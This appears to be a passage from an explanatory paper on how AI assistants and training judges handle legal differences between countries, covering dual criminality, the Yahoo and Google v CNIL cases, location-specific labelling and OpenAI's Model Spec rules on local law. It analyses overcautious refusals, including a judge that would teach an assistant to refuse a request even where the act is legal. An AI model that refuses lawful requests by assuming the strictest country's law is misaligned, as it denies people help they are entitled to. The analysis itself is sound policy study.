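Extradition law has a test that does not depend on human rights. Most countries hand over a suspect only if the act is a crime in both countries, a rule called dual criminality. In July 2018 a German court refused to send the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont to Spain on a charge of rebellion, because his conduct would not have been the equivalent crime in Germany. As a rule for a judge model, this becomes:

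Both(*a*) is true if Illegal(*a*, *j*₁, *t*, *p*) and Illegal(*a*, *j*₂, *t*, *p*) are both true.

The strictest-law default treats an act as illegal if one country forbids it, while this rule requires two countries to forbid it, so it favors helping. If the two countries are China and the United States, the dissident's question is answered.

If the judge applies dual criminality, counting an act as illegal only when two countries ban it, the result depends heavily on the second country. If that is always the United States, the judge ignores every ban that American law lacks, including Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, which a democratic parliament passed. If it is the user's home country, the judge approves a Canadian's request about smoking cannabis in her Singapore hotel, because Canada allows it. Dual criminality protects a suspect whom a foreign government wants to prosecute, but it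 would not protect the traveller, because she would already be in Singapore when the police arrested her.

### One rule for the world or one for each country

In 2000 a French anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. French law forbids displaying such items in public. Yahoo argued that it could not reliably tell which visitors were French, but the Paris court noted that the site showed visitors from France advertisements in French. Experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of visitors from France by their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked visitors whose location was unclear for their nationality. That November the court gave Yahoo three months to block French visitors from the items, after which it would owe 100,000 francs for each day it failed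 to comply.

In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions worldwide. It also asked an American court to declare the French order unenforceable, and a federal judge agreed that year on First Amendment grounds. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006 without settling the free speech question. French and American judges had each applied their own country's basic policy, but users everywhere ended up with the stricter rule.

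The EU Court of Justice took a more territorial approach in *Google v CNIL*. People in the EU can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine, and fined it €100,000 in 2016 for not doing so. In September 2019 the court ruled that EU law requires removal throughout the EU but not elsewhere, since many countries do not recognize the right or balance it differently against the public's interest in information. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in some cases. Nine days later it ruled that EU law also lets national courts order Facebook to remove defamatory posts worldwide.

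Social networks often withhold material in one country only. Twitter announced this practice in January 2012 and first used it that October, when it hid a neo-Nazi group's account from users in Germany at the request of the police but left it visible elsewhere.

A refusal that a company trains into a model works like a worldwide removal, because the same model answers people in Munich and Ohio. A filter that runs when someone uses the model can apply to just one country. But filtering a chatbot is harder than hiding an account the German police have identified, because the chatbot writes a new answer each time and the filter has to recognize the forbidden kind. Filtering by country would also make it easy for a government to silence its critics. China, for example, could ask the company to block a dissident's question.

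### Labels without users

Most of these rules depend on where the user is or where she will act. When a judge labels training examples, there is no user yet. The prompts come from paid writers, other models or old conversations, and the trained assistant will later answer people in every country the company serves. Wang and Suresh note that most studies of AI legal help start from a known setting, though a model must first infer which jurisdiction the user means. A training prompt that doesn't mention a place may contain no clue to the jurisdiction.

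Newer training methods can also leave the country unspecified. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons about requests using safety rules and example cases. The prompt that generates this reasoning tells the model to reflect on "applicable law", and it has slots for the request, the rules and the cases but not for a place.

A developer can get around the problem by inventing a location for the user. It adds a line such as "the user is in Ontario" to a training prompt, gives the feedback model Ontario's law and collects a label, then repeats this with Singapore and its law. If the preferred answer changes, the assistant can learn to take location into account. *CrossLex* shows one way to store the law. For each legal issue, it keeps separate records for China, California and Germany, each with a summary of the rule, the expected outcome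 and the supporting authorities.

If the place mattered in 2 percent of Bai and colleagues' 182,831 comparisons, and a developer labeled each of those under the laws of 50 countries, the number of labels would only roughly double. But the method fails if the judge does not follow the named law closely enough. The judge in the earlier cannabis example, which followed the named law only 40 percent of the way, slightly favored refusing even under German law. It would also favor refusing under Singapore's law, so the assistant might learn to refuse in both countries.

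The assistant also has to find out where the user is at the time of use, either from the user or from the company's software. Location software would probably get the dissident's location wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, so she may already be using a VPN that makes her appear to be in the Netherlands. The assistant would then help her but not warn her about Chinese law.

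### Answers that explain how the law varies

A developer could instead tell the judge to prefer answers that explain how the law varies when a request doesn't mention a location and the differences matter. The judge would then not need to know the location. If neither answer explained the differences, the developer could use the rewriting stage of Constitutional AI to produce one that did, by telling the model to check whether its draft assumes a country.

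The explanation costs every reader some time, so it is worth including only when the law is divided enough. Let *q* be the share of users for whom the act is illegal, and *c* the cost of reading the explanation. If the explanation prevents both wrong refusals and missed crimes, it is better than giving everyone the same answer when

*c* < min(*q* × C_miss, (1 − *q*) × C_over).

If a missed crime and a wrong refusal each count as 1 unit of harm and the explanation counts as 0.05, the explanation is worth including when between 5 and 95 percent of users would be breaking the law. If only one user in a thousand would be, it is worth including only if a missed crime is more than 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The traveller's question might meet even that condition, since a sentence about Singapore takes seconds to read and could keep someone out of prison.

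With this approach, the assistant can tell the user about a law without that law counting against the answer. A good answer to the dissident would say that China restricts unapproved VPNs, describe the risk, and still explain how to set one up. The judge would have to reward specific information, though, or the assistant might learn to add "laws vary by location" to every answer.

### Local rules after training

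The developer could also leave disputed laws out of the training labels and add local rules later, through instructions the model receives before each conversation or filters on its answers. Kolt and colleagues describe how a system could determine the jurisdiction from live location data, information about the user or the business, or a contract that specifies it, and then look up the law in a regularly updated database. They want developers to test how accurately systems identify the jurisdiction, and note that some methods adapt to new laws faster than others.

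Local rules are better at adding restrictions than at removing them, because a filter can block an answer but can't produce one that the model has learned to refuse. A developer that plans to rely on local rules should therefore train the model to be lenient where countries disagree and strict about acts that practically every country bans. This approach gives the developer little control over models that anyone can download, such as Llama and Qwen, because whoever runs a copy can decide which local rules to add.

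### OpenAI's rule for local law

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to comply with applicable law, including local law in local deployments. It adds that this may depend on "the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". By "developer" OpenAI means a business that builds on its models, so both the user's location and the business's may matter. The document does not explain what to do when their laws conflict, for example when a patient in Texas uses a New York clinic's app.

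Compliance with local law must also be consistent with OpenAI's "red-line principles", which put human safety and human rights first and rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. They work like a human rights floor, but OpenAI wrote and interprets them. If local law requires the assistant to omit something, each response must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. If a country banned advice on VPNs, a local version of ChatGPT could therefore withhold the instructions from a dissident, but it would have to tell her that it had left them out and why.

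OpenAI has since updated the document. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a December 2025 update, mostly about teenagers, and an August 2026 update that also covers questions with false premises and the model's own limits. Neither summary mentions local law, but both updates included small changes that the notes do not describe.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot of a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia. It promises that in the company's own consumer products, localization may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. The Model Spec encourages but does not require other businesses to make the same commitment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users and businesses cannot override its rules against breaking the law, but acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows the user's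 full situation".

A separate section of the Model Spec, on what users do, tells the assistant to refuse requests to facilitate "illicit behavior", again without naming a country. This rule has the highest level of authority, so not even a later instruction from OpenAI can override it. The section on applicable law is one level lower. If the company told the model that growing cannabis at home is legal in Ontario, this could help the model decide that doing so there is not illicit, but it could not override the rule.

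The Model Spec also tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. Applied to location, this would mean assuming the user is somewhere the act is legal, the opposite of the strictest-law default. The assistant would help the dissident as long as she did not mention China, but it might say nothing about Singapore when telling the traveller that she can carry 30 grams.
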